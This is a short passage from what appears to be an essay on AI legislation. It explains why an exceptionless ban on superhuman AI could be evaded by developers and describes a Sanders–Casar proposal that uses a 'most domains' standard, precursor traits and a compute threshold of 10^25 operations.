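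A standard with no exceptions is also a bad basis for a law. If a government banned only AI that is better than humans at all cognitive tasks, a developer could comply by leaving its model worse than humans at a single minor task. Sanders and Casar avoid this by requiring AI to surpass humans in only "most" domains, by listing the precursor traits, and by pausing work on any system whose training takes more than a fixed amount of computing. Stan gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone with the records can check whether a system exceeds this threshold, but it doesn't measure intelligence.
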